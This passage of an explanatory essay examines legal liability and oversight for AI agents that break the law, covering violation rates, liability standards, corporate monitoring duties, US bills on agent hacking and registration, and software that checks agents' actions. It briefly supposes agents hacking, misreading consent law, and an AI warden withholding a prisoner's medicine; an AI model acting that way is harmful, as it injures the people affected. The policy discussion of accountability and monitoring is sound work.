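No threshold will prevent every violation. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and makes an illegal mistake in 0.1% of them will commit an average of ten violations a day, or about 3,650 a year. The violations may come in bursts, since copies of the agent would probably repeat the same mistake.

Checking a few actions each day would catch very few violations. If violations are independent, a reviewer who checks 100 random actions has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. She would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

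This is why the record should include the rule that each act relied on. Once someone discovers that the agent has misread the German consent rule, the company can search the log for every email that depended on that reading. It can then correct all copies of the agent at once, which is much easier than retraining a thousand employees.

### Who answers for the remaining violations

The victims of those ten daily violations will want to hold someone responsible. An agent has no money, so in practice they will pursue a person or a company.

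The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer and held the airline responsible.

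California's AB 316 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. They can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault, so the statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

Companies are also trying to pass responsibility to each other. Dickinson Wright says that a major AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can decide which company pays, but they generally can't stop someone who never agreed to them from suing the provider.

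### Reasonable care or strict liability

*Law-Following AI* includes two options for legislators, who could require companies to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law or make companies strictly liable when the agents don't. Suppose each of the ten daily violations costs someone $50, or $500 in total, and a better checking system would prevent all of them for $600 a day. A company that only has to take reasonable care could probably do without the system, and the victims would bear the $500. Under strict liability, the company still wouldn't buy the system, but it would have to compensate the victims.

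If the system's price fell to $300, both standards would give the company a reason to buy it. But under reasonable care, a victim might first have to prove that a sensible company would have bought it.

Strict liability is therefore simpler and better for victims, but it could discourage the use of helpful agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that it would deter companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Insurance may not make agents much safer. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, a similar field.

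Juries may not compare costs as neatly as in the $600 example. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which people deciding whether someone was negligent gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. This could be a problem if many companies use similar agents, because a precaution that all the agents skip would become uncommon, and skipping it would then seem reasonable.

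Another proposal from the workshop would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. Suppose humans do a million jobs a year and cause injury in 0.3% of them, while AI agents do nine million and cause injury in 0.1%. The combined rate is 0.12%, so a typical agent passes and an agent with a rate of 0.15% fails. If humans did nine million of the jobs and agents did one million, the combined rate would be 0.28% and both agents would pass.

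This standard has the advantage of becoming stricter as safer agents take over the work, but it ignores how serious the injuries are and how many jobs each agent does. It also requires data on injuries, but many violations of privacy or copyright law go unnoticed.

### Companies as a model

Companies, like AI agents, are artificial, and they act through many people whom nobody can watch all the time. *Law-Following AI* points out that the law punishes companies after they break it, but also lets people form them only for lawful purposes, allows courts to dissolve persistent offenders, and requires directors to watch for violations.

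*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what the duty to watch can involve. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream. A shareholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because he had plausibly claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors had to make a good-faith effort to find out whether the ice cream was safe, though they did not have to guarantee that it was. Similarly, the directors of a company whose agents email thousands of strangers a day could require regular reports on complaints and errors.

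A compliance programme mainly protects the directors. The company may still have to pay for harm its agents cause, and it should, since it chose to use them and benefits from them.

The model works less well for government. *Law-Following AI* imagines a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by having staff withhold his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But an AI warden isn't a "person" under that law, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner could have no remedy. Congress could allow lawsuits against the federal government for what its AI agents do. It could also make an agent's official acts void unless someone had shown in advance that the agent follows the law.

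### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced this bill on 1 October 2026. It covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to the coffee-machine company's emails.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers could face criminal and civil liability under the bill if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. This is close to a reasonable-care standard, except that developers who fail to meet it could go to prison. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage by hacking. If the final text keeps that word, courts will have to decide what it means for an agent to be reckless, and could use an objective test like the one in *Law-Following AI*.

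The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among proposals that the next Congress might consider. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto the bill.

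Courts may act sooner. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

### Registering agents

A victim can't sue anyone without knowing whose agent caused the harm. Several proposals would therefore require or encourage people to register their agents.

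The AI AGENT Act, a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he formally introduced it in July. The bill is mainly about shopping and other consumer services. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that it would let users choose an agent to deal with large online platforms for them. The user's permission would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the agent would owe the user a duty of loyalty. Goodman thinks some of what this requires doesn't exist yet, such as a way for agents to know each consumer's interests.

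The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways for organisations to find, verify, monitor and cut off agents on their networks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would put "a driver’s license on every AI agent", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. A better comparison may be a number plate, which helps the police find out who is responsible for a car but doesn't show that the driver has passed a test. Knowing who built an agent likewise doesn't show that it follows the law.

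Blycha and colleagues want to attach the law to the agent as well. In their design, each registered agent is linked to at least one legally responsible person or company and carries a digital legal document that limits what it may do. Software checks the agent's actions against these limits and the current law as it works.

This should work well for limits that a program can check, such as a ban on emailing German addresses without a record of consent. The software could block the 500 German emails even if the agent had misread the law. A ban on misleading emails is much harder to enforce this way, because the software would have to judge what is misleading and could make the same mistakes as the agent. Blycha and colleagues list drafting the limits as one weakness of their design, and they still consider testing the design in practice an open question.

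Criminals also won't register their agents voluntarily. *Law-Following AI* suggests that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an ID showing it has passed a legal compliance test. If banks and large websites did the same, the gang that extorted money from Kendall would find it harder to move the money. But the gang could still threaten him by email. A small business that couldn't afford the test might also lose access to important services.

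Registration makes most sense for agents that can spend money, enter private accounts or exercise government power. Registering them would help victims find out whom to sue and let officials quickly shut down every copy of a faulty agent. Registration would be excessive for an agent that only sorts its owner's photographs.
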